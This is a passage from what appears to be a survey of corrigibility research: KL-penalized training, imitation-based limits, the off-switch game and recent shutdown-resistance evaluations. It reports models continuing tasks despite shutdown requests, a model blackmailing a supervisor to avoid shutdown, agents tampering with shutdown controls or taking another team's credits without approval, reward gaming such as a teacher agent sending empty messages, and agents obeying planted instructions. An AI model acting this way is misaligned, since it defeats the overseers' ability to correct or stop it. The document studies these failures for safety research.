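π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026) gives the full derivation and shows that no other policy does as well. The result resembles a quantilizer with a gradual slope in place of a cutoff. Every response keeps some probability, and higher rewards raise it exponentially.

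Best-of-n can imitate this distribution. Khalaf and colleagues describe a version called Best-of-Poisson, in which the program picks n at random before each use. If rewards are evenly spread, its divergence is within 0.007 of that of the ideal policy with the same average reward. The two methods can therefore behave very similarly for ordinary rewards, but they differ when a high reward is extremely rare.

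### How a small divergence can hide a large increase

Suppose a harmful response has probability one in a million under the reference model and gets a reward of 1, while every other response gets 0. With β = 0.1, the KL-penalized policy multiplies the odds of the harmful response by e¹⁰, about 22,000, which raises its probability to 2.2%. The KL divergence is only 0.19, far below the 1.40 for best-of-10, because the policy is almost unchanged the other 98% of the time.

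The same calculation shows how much a given divergence allows in the worst case:

| Rule | Highest possible probability of a one-in-a-million response |
|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 0.001% |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.001% |
| Any policy with a divergence of at most 1.40 | About 13% |
| Any policy with a divergence of at most 2.30 | About 20% |

A KL penalty limits an average over responses, whereas best-of-n sampling and quantilization limit the probability of each response separately. The KL penalty still offers some protection, because a policy with finite divergence from the reference model cannot produce a response to which that model gives probability zero.

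The penalty also protects against moderate errors in the reward. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) applies a theorem that the KL-penalized policy does as well as possible in the worst case over a certain set of reward errors. In this set, the reward for a response with original probability p may be too high by at most β · ln(1/p), so rarer responses are allowed larger errors. The limit is 1.4 for the harmful response above. If the harm would actually lower the true reward by 1,000, the error is far outside the set and the guarantee doesn't apply.

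### When the reference model only predicts trusted people

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) objects to treating the reference model as the trusted source, as this section has so far, because the model only predicts what trusted people would do. A predictor has to give some probability to actions it can't rule out, including some that those people would never take. If an office clerk would never delete the backups, but the model gives deletion a probability of 0.001, a policy that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the clerk.

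Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. It considers every computable hypothesis about how people act, and a hypothesis whose program is one bit longer starts with half the weight. The imitator has watched trusted people for as long as one likes. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about the people, and any simple event that has never happened so far.
2. Write a second hypothesis that is identical until the event occurs and pursues the agent's utility function from then on.
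3. The second program is longer by only Δ bits, enough to describe the event, the utility function, one number and a short search procedure.
4. All past data fit both hypotheses equally well, so the second still has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
5. When the event occurs, an agent can therefore switch to near-optimal pursuit of its utility function at a divergence of roughly Δ · ln 2 from the imitator.

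If Δ were 20 bits, the switch would add about 13.9 nats to the KL divergence, once, however long the agent then kept optimizing. More data about the people barely helps, because it only leaves fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one left grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

This argument is a bigger problem for KL budgets than for small limits on each response. If the imitator gives a harmful plan a probability of one in a million, a total KL budget of 13.9 nats lets the agent carry it out with certainty. Best-of-10 over whole plans would still carry it out with a probability of at most one in 100,000. A quantilizer would lose its protection only if q were near one in a million.

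### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher talking with a student, and the unmodified model played the student. The agent earned more reward when an automatic sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent's design limited its total KL divergence from the unmodified model to 10 or 20 per conversation.

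With a KL budget of 20, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each. Short turns also let the teacher collect more rewards before the conversation ended. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which the unmodified model also gave further silence a high probability, so continuing added almost no divergence. With a budget of 10, the teacher was less reliably silent but still used nearly all of its budget on silence. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the divergence per token was lower.

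In paired transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the unmodified model to the agent 84.7% of the time at a budget of 10, and 88.7% at 20. A budget of 10 corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly ignored the student. The agent therefore probably differed more from real teachers than from the model of them.

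The experiment supports the claim that predictive models let agents exploit simple patterns with little KL penalty. It doesn't show that near-optimal policies are usually simple, which the theorem also requires. The experiment was also small, with three agents at the higher budget and three at the lower, after the researchers discarded a fourth that had learned too little. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) finds a similar weakness in penalties that GRPO applies token by token. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training can change the answer's few tokens with little penalty and leave the reasoning before it almost untouched.

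Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps only the more plausible hypotheses about the people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns:

| | Ask | Archive | Delete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |

With the remaining probability of 0.1, the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the imitator keeps the true hypothesis among those it considers, it never gives an action more probability than the people it imitates would. Any policy close to the imitator is therefore at least as close to those people. Requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a real language model, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend a group of models as a substitute where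 mistakes could be catastrophic. The method would also limit an agent whose best ideas no person would have had.

### Whether current training keeps the penalty

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models used a KL penalty toward a predictive base model. Developers of reasoning models have since begun to drop it. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, leaves it out because a model that learns long reasoning may move far from its starting point anyway. *Magistral* (2025), on Mistral's reasoning models, gives the same reason and adds that running a reference copy of the model takes extra compute. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports that the copy did not fit in memory.

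These are sensible reasons for dropping the penalty if its purpose is to help training, but if its purpose is safety, large drift is a reason to keep it. DAPO addresses reward hacking differently, by replacing the reward model with an automatic check of the answer, but agents can exploit such checks too.

Methods for training agents also differ in whether they use a KL penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains a model to use tools, sets the penalty's weight to zero, and the training objective in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) has no KL term, but *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) describes the penalty as typical for agents. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps it in a training stage that combines reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences, but varies its strength by subject and finds that a weak penalty or none can help in mathematics. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, training on human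 feedback usually keeps the penalty because the policy might otherwise exploit errors in the reward model. These are all published methods, so they are weak evidence about companies that keep their methods secret.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) defends the KL penalty on technical grounds, calling it a prerequisite for a non-degenerate optimal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective makes no reference to the base model without the penalty. Any policy that always earns the top reward is then equally good, however strange its responses.

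Training without the penalty usually still uses clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. But clipping compares the model with a recent version of itself, so changes can accumulate. Increases of 20% in each of 100 updates would multiply a very small probability by about 80 million. The KL penalty in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) has the same limitation because it measures divergence from a recent snapshot. That penalty keeps training stable, since GRPO collapsed without it when rewards were sparse, but it doesn't keep the model close to a policy that people have chosen to trust.

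Even a penalty toward a fixed reference model may not work as written. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that GRPO's usual estimate of the divergence pushes the model in a systematically different direction from the true penalty. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a corrected estimate. The formula for π(y) therefore describes the target of some current training, and real models may not reach it.

### Whether a model trained by reinforcement learning can be the base

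Best-of-n works with any model, including one already trained with reinforcement learning. The n-fold limit still holds, but it is relative to the trained model's probabilities, including those of any bad behavior it learned. If that model cheats in one answer in 20 and the reward model scores cheating answers higher, best-of-10 cheats about 40% of the time. The agent in Camera Dropbox that learned to block the camera would be useless as a trusted base.

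Going back to the pre-trained model doesn't solve the problem, because it imitates all kinds of writers, including malicious ones, and is often bad at long tasks. Selecting its rare successes would take many samples and loosen the limit on harm, as happens when a quantilizer selects very rare plans. A model fine-tuned on demonstrations that people have checked is closer to what Taylor had in mind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the reference model in training on human feedback is often a fine-tuned model of this general kind, but Cohen and colleagues' objection applies to such a model too.

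Even that stage may no longer come before reinforcement learning. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the developers first trained specialist models by large-scale reinforcement learning, then used their outputs as training data for the final model. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the last stage minimizes the KL divergence between the final model and more than ten such specialists. This uses the same formula as a KL penalty, but it pulls the final model toward models that were already optimized for reward. If a specialist has learned to game its tests, staying close to it preserves that behavior in the final model.

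Developers could instead base their trust on measurement. If a model never disables a shutdown switch in 30,000 independent test runs, they can be about 95% confident that its rate of doing so is below one in 10,000, and best-of-10 over whole runs would then keep the rate below one in 1,000. This works however they trained the model, but it requires the model to act in deployment as it did in the tests, and 30,000 runs may miss a habit that appears only in a situation the testers never thought of.

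## How today's agents respond to shutdown requests

Utility indifference and the later proposals guard against a failure that theory predicts, in which an agent resists shutdown because it can't achieve its goal once stopped. As far as the public record shows, developers trained today's language-model agents without these methods, so the agents' behavior is a test of the prediction.

### An interrupted mathematics quiz

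Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems. The models ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script that shut the model down. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) still answered later problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

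An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if that interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when Grok 4 was told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

The models might have resisted because they valued their own survival, or because they were trying to finish the quiz. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried to separate these explanations in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). In their version, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to collect several problems and submit all the answers at the end, so an early shutdown wasted its work. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was the command that would shut it down. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

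| What the model was told | Complied |
|---|---|
| Only that the next command would shut it down | 7% |
| In advance, to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| That shutdown came before all other instructions, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after submitting its answers | 100% |

The models o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. The last row best distinguishes the explanations, because an agent whose goal was survival itself would still have a reason to resist after the quiz, while one whose only goal was to finish the quiz would not. Gemini's written reasoning also pointed to the quiz. In a third of the non-compliant runs in the first row, it included speculation that getting around the shutdown might be the real puzzle.

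Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere. They also tried the clarified prompts from Schlatter's group, which removed less of the resistance to shutdown.

A commenter on their essay replied that this was the predicted failure after all. The commenter argued that the model had worked out that a shutdown would prevent it from doing its task, and that the clearer prompt only gave it a stronger reason to obey. One of the researchers answered that it matters where the goal comes from. Operators who set a goal in the prompt can limit it in the same prompt, but they can't so easily limit a goal that the model got from training and carries into every session. The commenter doubted that operators could write a prompt against each harmful strategy.

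Both are right about part of the problem. In the quiz, an agent protects its task as the theory describes. The quiz also shows that a sentence can make an agent respect human wishes, which the agent in the car factory did not do.

### Shortcuts at work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, looked for similar behavior in seven tasks resembling ordinary office work. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent had to submit its analyses before a virtual machine shut down. It could request an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls.

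Across ten models, agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The policy permitted the shortcut in 18 of the 86 runs, so not all of them were disobedience.

Whether the models took the shortcut depended more on its usefulness than on the pressure in the prompt. When the policy forbade the shortcut, they took it in 4 of 210 runs if the official procedure worked and in 37 of 210 if that procedure could not succeed. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. When the policy permitted the shortcut, they took it in 17 runs if it helped with the task and in 1 run if it didn't.

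Most of the agents that broke the rules had tried the official procedure first. In one task, a team needed 500 more credits to keep a cloud service running. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team without the finance department's approval, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

### Requests in the middle of a task

The largest test of shutdown itself uses recordings of agents at work. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, cut each recording at some point, inserted a shutdown request and asked a model to continue from there. The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or first ask the harness to check the request's cryptographic signature. Continuing the task also counted as non-compliance.

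The recordings came from three sources: SWE-bench Verified, which consists of bugs in real software projects; Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks; and SWE-chat, which records developers working with coding agents. Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each source, using six versions of the request and ten cutting points, for a total of 63,000 tests. The non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

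The averages hide large differences between models. The table also includes two smaller experiments without the signature check, which show why it matters.

| Model | SWE-chat, with check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | Stopped by a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.1% | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7% | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
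| Kimi K3 | 1.8% | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

In the version without the check, the request was plain text that anyone could have written, and most models ignored it more often, usually by carrying on without comment. For the last column, Biyani and colleagues hid a request in a file or database result that the agent read during its task. An agent should not obey such a request, since a stranger could have put it there. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always obeyed genuine requests, but it obeyed most of the planted ones too.

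Holtman proposed signed messages to keep an agent from tampering with its shutdown button. Here a signature also protects the agent from impostors. But the version with the signature check also named a trusted operator and listed the possible responses, so the signature may not explain all of the improvement.

Some agents confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine and still didn't stop. These cases made up 60.8% of non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench.

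### The reasons agents give

Biyani and colleagues had another model sort the non-compliant responses by their stated reason. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious (38.6%). Most of these responses came from Qwen, and few of them used the signature check. On SWE-chat, the most common reason was that the task came first (25.8%). Another 18.5% agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which looks more like a misunderstanding of the interface than resistance. On SWE-bench, about half of the responses gave no reason.

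Several details are consistent with agents trying to finish their tasks. Kimi K3 treated a warning about its token budget as a reason to hurry, although the same message told it to stop. In another test, it confirmed the signature but postponed the shutdown because its finished repair was still "unsubmitted". DeepSeek's non-compliance on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% near the start of the recordings to 6.1% near the end. In all three sources, agents resisted least when they were told that the task was cancelled and nobody would use the changes, as an agent trying to produce a result has little reason to continue once that result is worthless.

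The test begins when the shutdown request arrives, so it can't detect an agent that keeps people from making one. The agent in Holtman's car factory, which lobbied against pressing the shutdown button but obeyed when it was pressed, would have passed. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that they tested only goals that the agents received in their prompts.

### What the theorems assumed

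If the assumptions in Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* held, we would expect much more resistance to shutdown. For example, if an agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and can revisit some state at every step, the visits are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 times the state's reward. If shutdown earns 5 once and the state earns 0.2 per visit, the agent prefers shutdown because staying on is worth only 2. If the two rewards are swapped, the agent prefers to stay on, which is worth 50, while shutdown is worth 0.2.

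If there are n such states, each goal that favors shutdown has at least n counterparts that don't. The share of goals that avoid shutdown is therefore at least n/(n + 1), which is 90% for nine states. Thorstad objected that this share is a probability only if training is equally likely to produce each of these goals. The proof also assumes that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

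A language model asked in English to stop working on a program is hardly in such a new situation, because it has seen many such requests and programs. The models in ShutdownMod failed to comply in about 2% of tests overall, which supports Thorstad's objection. Krakovna and Kramar themselves listed both assumptions as simplifications for later work to examine.

Thorstad makes a different criticism of Thornley's theorem, which compares what the agent expects with and without a press of the button. Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. The request can change the agent's beliefs, because it is a sign that continuing might end badly. It can also change the agent's preferences. An agent might prefer to keep working if nobody objects, but prefer to obey if asked to stop. Thorstad compares this agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting from the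 street but drops it when told to. After a request, such an agent cares whether it interferes with the button, which violates one of the theorem's conditions.

The point about beliefs helps only if the agent already cares about the bad outcome. An agent that wants only paperclips would learn from the request that people are worried, but would carry on. The point about preferences fits most of the agents in ShutdownMod fairly well. However, it applies only after the request, and a dog that drops things on command may still learn to eat them out of sight. Thornley's theorem also concerns attempts to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, which ShutdownMod doesn't test and the dog example doesn't address.

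### Whether this record counts against the theory

Some critics conclude that the older mathematics is irrelevant to language models. It describes an agent with one fixed utility function, and these critics see little sign that people, animals or language models work that way. Early writers expected an AI to avoid shutdown by default once it understood that it ran on a computer people could turn off. Current models understand this, and they usually stop when asked. The critics also object to counting each case of resistance as confirmation of the theory while dismissing each case of compliance as a sign that the model is weak.

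Defenders of the theory reply that present models have few goals that outlast a session, so they have little to gain from avoiding shutdown. They add that a sensible agent would not attempt an escape that was bound to fail. This defense gets weaker as agents take on longer tasks. The evidence on whether more capable models resist more is mixed so far. The three strongest models resisted most in the mathematics quiz, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had some of the lowest resistance rates in ShutdownMod when they could check the request.

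The other reply is that models behave well because they know they are being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to be 0% misaligned in Anthropic's evaluations, but had in fact become much better at recognizing them.

To check whether agents behaved well because they recognized a test, Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. The average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to transcripts of real use. SWE-chat's non-compliance rate fell between the other two, although it should have been the highest if recognition were the main cause of good behavior. This is only moderate evidence, because the judges were not the models under test and the three sources used different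 interfaces. In the quiz, models that suspected a test also sometimes resisted.

Finishing a task may not be the only motive for resisting shutdown. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models, perhaps because they were averse to harming other agents.

The record is hard to reconcile with the claim that any capable agent will resist shutdown by default. It provides much less evidence about the conditional claim that Soares and colleagues proved, which concerns an agent that maximizes a single objective and gives no weight to its operators' wishes. Today's agents evidently give weight to those wishes, and developers train them to.

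### Deference from written principles

Developers describe the conduct they want and train a model to follow the description, rather than calculating a correcting term. Anthropic, for example, wrote a 20,000-word constitution for Claude and uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning (discussed in Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, *Scaling Laws*, 2026). Anthropic's announcement of the current version, *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), states that when aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

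An agent that maximizes U_N would not act on this reason, so the method depends on whether the trained model acts on it in situations that training didn't cover.

In an earlier Anthropic experiment, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often each version took the harmful option in three scenarios of this kind: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

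| Extra training | Amount of text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on examples of the right action had little effect until the examples included good reasons for it. In the training data for the last row, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, so the data is quite different from the test. This training also produced the best results on a broader automated audit, where training on scenarios similar to the test had not helped. Most of its effect came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution, and without that step the rate was 19%.

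Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they are first trained on documents about different specifications.

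There are also signs that what models learn in this training can fail to carry over to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on scenarios like the blackmail test, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Its low rate may therefore be partly due to training on similar scenarios, as well as to recognizing tests. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it believes itself.

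Lindsey (2026) is less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reporting that in Anthropic's experience, alignment training often generalizes poorly and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some methods generalized much better than others on older models. Lindsey adds that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes stated reasons like those in ShutdownMod a poorer guide to why an agent didn't stop.

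Anthropic has used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* for every production model since Opus 4.5, which would include Fable 5. In ShutdownMod, Fable 5 disobeyed at most 0.1% of the requests it could check, but 23% of unsigned requests on Terminal-Bench. A model that has learned to respect appropriate oversight might well behave like this, since it has to judge whether a request comes from someone entitled to make it. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on requests it could check, so the constitution may not explain Fable 5's result. Either way, an operator who sends Fable 5 an unsigned shutdown request in the middle of a task can't count on it to stop.

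## What corrigibility research loses and gains without separate modules

When Claude Fable 5 keeps working after an unsigned shutdown request, nobody can inspect it to tell whether the cause was doubt about the request or a greater weight on its task. In a modular planner, these two causes would be in separate modules. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the most developed current argument for keeping the modules separate, building on a simple game about an off switch.

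### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that tries to maximize a person's utility without knowing exactly what it is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, and it has three options:

- Act at once, bypassing the person, for a payoff of U.
- Switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for 0.

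A rational person allows the action only when it does some good, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The robot's incentive to leave the off switch alone is the amount by which this exceeds the better of the other two options:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ is never negative. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 4 and waiting is worth 7, so Δ is 3. Utility indifference at best gives an agent no reason to interfere with its switch, but this robot has a reason to keep the switch working, because it can learn about its own objective from the person's decision.

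That reason depends on the robot's uncertainty and the person's judgment. If the person decides correctly with probability p, waiting is worth 10p − 3 in the example, so the robot bypasses anyone who is right less than 70% of the time. A robot that was certain the action was worth 10 would bypass anyone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that bypassing a person is sometimes right, since a self-driving car shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler traveling alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also proves that when the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

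Private information can have the same effect. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person has limited information, and the robot's best strategy sometimes avoids shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational. The robot defers only when deferring is useful, so it may not defer if it knows that an action is safe but looks dangerous to the person. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the robot defer less.

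### Five utilities in order of priority

Nayebi therefore rewards deference directly. A preliminary result explains why an ordinary reward won't do. It concerns agents that maximize a single stream of discounted rewards, in environments with three features:

- One action shuts the agent down, and it earns 0 from then on.
- Another action rewires the reward to a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward.
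- Some catastrophic states carry a positive reward by mistake.

The agent avoids shutdown whenever continuing is worth more than 0, and it rewires its reward whenever it can. If a large enough reward lies beyond a catastrophe, the agent goes through the catastrophe to get the reward. So no single reward stream can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every such environment.

Nayebi's agent instead adds up five weighted utilities. The weights below are an illustration.

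| Utility | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | 10 |
| Switch access | Minus the expected change in whether the off switch works | 7 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | 6 |
| Low impact | A form of the AUP penalty, from 0 to −1 | 5 |
| Task | Between −B and B | 1 |

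The weights w₁ to w₅ must decrease down the list and satisfy three further conditions, where c is the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero:

w₁ > w₃ + w₄/2 + B·w₅

w₃ > w₄/2 + B·w₅

w₄ > (2B/c)·w₅

With B = 1 and c = 0.5, the weights in the table meet them. The next table shows what this achieves.

| What the agent does | Total utility |
|---|---|
| Waits, tells the truth, has no impact | At least 10 + 6 − 1 = 15 |
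| The same, with the smallest possible impact | At most 10 + 6 − 2.5 + 1 = 14.5 |
| Waits but lies | At most 10 − 6 + 1 = 5 |
| Acts without approval | At most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3 |

Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy always waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and does the task as well as those limits allow, because no gain on the task can make up for breaking them. The result holds however the robot and the person share information, so the difficulty in the partially observable game disappears.

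With end-to-end training, researchers lose this kind of proof, which shows before the agent runs how it will resolve a conflict between its task and shutdown. Training on human preferences combines obedience and helpfulness into one learned score, with no guarantee of which will take priority when they conflict.

The proof supports ranked safety terms more than it supports separate reward streams. Nayebi's agent still maximizes one number. It avoids the preliminary result because that number includes large rewards for deference, and because the later multi-round theorem caps the reward in any round, which excludes the rewiring action.

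Deferring on these terms would also require a coding agent that makes 1,000 tool calls to ask for approval 1,000 times, and people who approve many requests stop reading them closely. Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can still do harm in this situation. If a person approves everything, the agent carries out an action worth −2 even when shutting down would have been worth −1. The proof that people benefit on average therefore assumes that they are vigilant, in Carey and Everitt's sense.

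### When the agent has to learn its utilities

A real agent would only approximate these utilities. For a single round, Nayebi proves that

probability of a violation ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) · (ε_ctrl + 4·ε_model)

Here ε_model is the largest error in the learned total utility, ε_ctrl is how far the agent falls short of the best policy, and the Δs are the margins by which the weights favor deference, truth and low impact. In the example, the margins are 1, 5 and 0.5, so the first factor is 3.2. If ε_model and ε_ctrl are both 0.01, the bound is 3.2 × 0.05, or 16%.

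The bound gets much worse over several rounds, because each round adds a term 1/γ times as large as the one before, where γ is the discount factor. The margins it needs also can't exist unless γ is below 1/3 or the designers clip the rewards. With γ = 0.3, the bound for ten rounds is about 73,000 times the bound for one. An agent that discounts so steeply barely plans ahead, and its errors would have to be tiny for the bound to be useful. The accompanying guarantee of benefit over several rounds covers almost no cases because, as Nayebi defines the terms, it requires the worst safe round to be worth as much as the best possible one.

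Nayebi also asks whether anyone could check an agent after an attacker has altered it. No program can do so for every agent. For any program P, someone could build an agent that runs P and disables its own off switch if P ever finishes. A universal checker would have to work out whether P finishes, which is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it in general. This limit applies to both modular and end-to-end agents. It is still possible to prove something about a particular design, or to check an agent over a limited number of steps. Nayebi shows that the limited check is feasible without revealing the agent's weights.

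Much of the design remains to be built. The July 2025 version suggested how to get a signal for each utility from existing language models. For example, the signal for deference would come from the probability of a token that stops the run, and the signal for truthfulness from checks against retrieved documents. The January 2026 version omits these suggestions and says the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs". Developers would have to extend the measures of truthfulness and impact from chats of about 4,000 tokens to agents that use tools for hours. They would also need ways to set the weights automatically and to measure impact in open-ended work such as programming.

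More basically, the weighted total is only a training reward, and a network trained on it may not pursue it. The theorems account for this through ε_ctrl, which compares the agent with the best possible policy, but nobody knows how to measure ε_ctrl for a language model.

### Editing, questioning and diagnosing an agent

Suppose operators discover their agent treats changes to log files as harmless. In Nayebi's design, they could add an auxiliary goal that depends on the logs, and the agent's next decision would take it into account. They could also raise the weight on impact and use simple arithmetic to work out the side effects of that change. Raising it from 5 to 6 in the example would break the first condition, because 10 is not more than 6 + 3 + 1, so the higher weights would have to rise too.

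The nearest equivalents for a language model are a new prompt and more training. Nobody can calculate the effect of either in advance, as Grok 4's uneven response to the instructions in the mathematics quiz showed.

A modular planner also lets researchers inspect the agent's predictions. If the warehouse robot's world model gives the short aisle a 70% chance of being clear, the robot uses that same figure to choose its route. A language model can be prompted for a similar estimate, but the new text it generates may have little to do with how it chose its action.

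Developers can add a separate predictor to fill this gap, but results so far are mixed. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) finds that safety does not steadily improve as agents rely more on a world model's predictions. Using the predictions to constrain actions protected some agents in some environments, but it could also reduce the share of tasks they completed, and it required much more computation.

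Failures are easier to trace when beliefs and goals are in separate modules. If a planner deletes a backup because its world model didn't predict the loss, the designer has to improve the world model. If the planner predicted the loss but gave it too little weight, the designer has to change the objective. With Fable 5, developers can only vary the request and see how its behavior changes. It complied better when requests were signed, which suggests that doubt about the sender mattered, but the signed version differed in other ways too. The advantage of modules shrinks if each one is a large network, because an error inside a learned world model can be just as hard to find.

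### Passing safety on to subagents

Nayebi's agent creates other agents through a "spawn" action, which copies the agent's five utilities and their weights. Every descendant then has the same priorities, so Soares and colleagues' fourth requirement holds by construction. The guarantee covers only what counts as spawning under the design, and the control software in the building-site example might not count.

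Causal indifference, another modular method, evaluates actions as if something outside the agent's control had set the operators' instruction. Carey and Everitt credit it with giving an agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building subagents that won't stop, but it gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed.

An end-to-end agent is easy to copy, since a copy of a language model keeps everything that training put into the original. But developers can't extract the model's tendency to comply with shutdown and install it in a different model. Even a copy with identical weights may behave differently in a new role, and a subagent with a narrow prompt may never be told that an operator has begun a shutdown.

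### Current designs with an explicit objective or model

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, advocates an "objective-driven" architecture that resembles the modular planner. A learned world model predicts the results of possible actions, a cost module scores those results, and the agent searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. Designers would write safety guardrails directly into the cost module.

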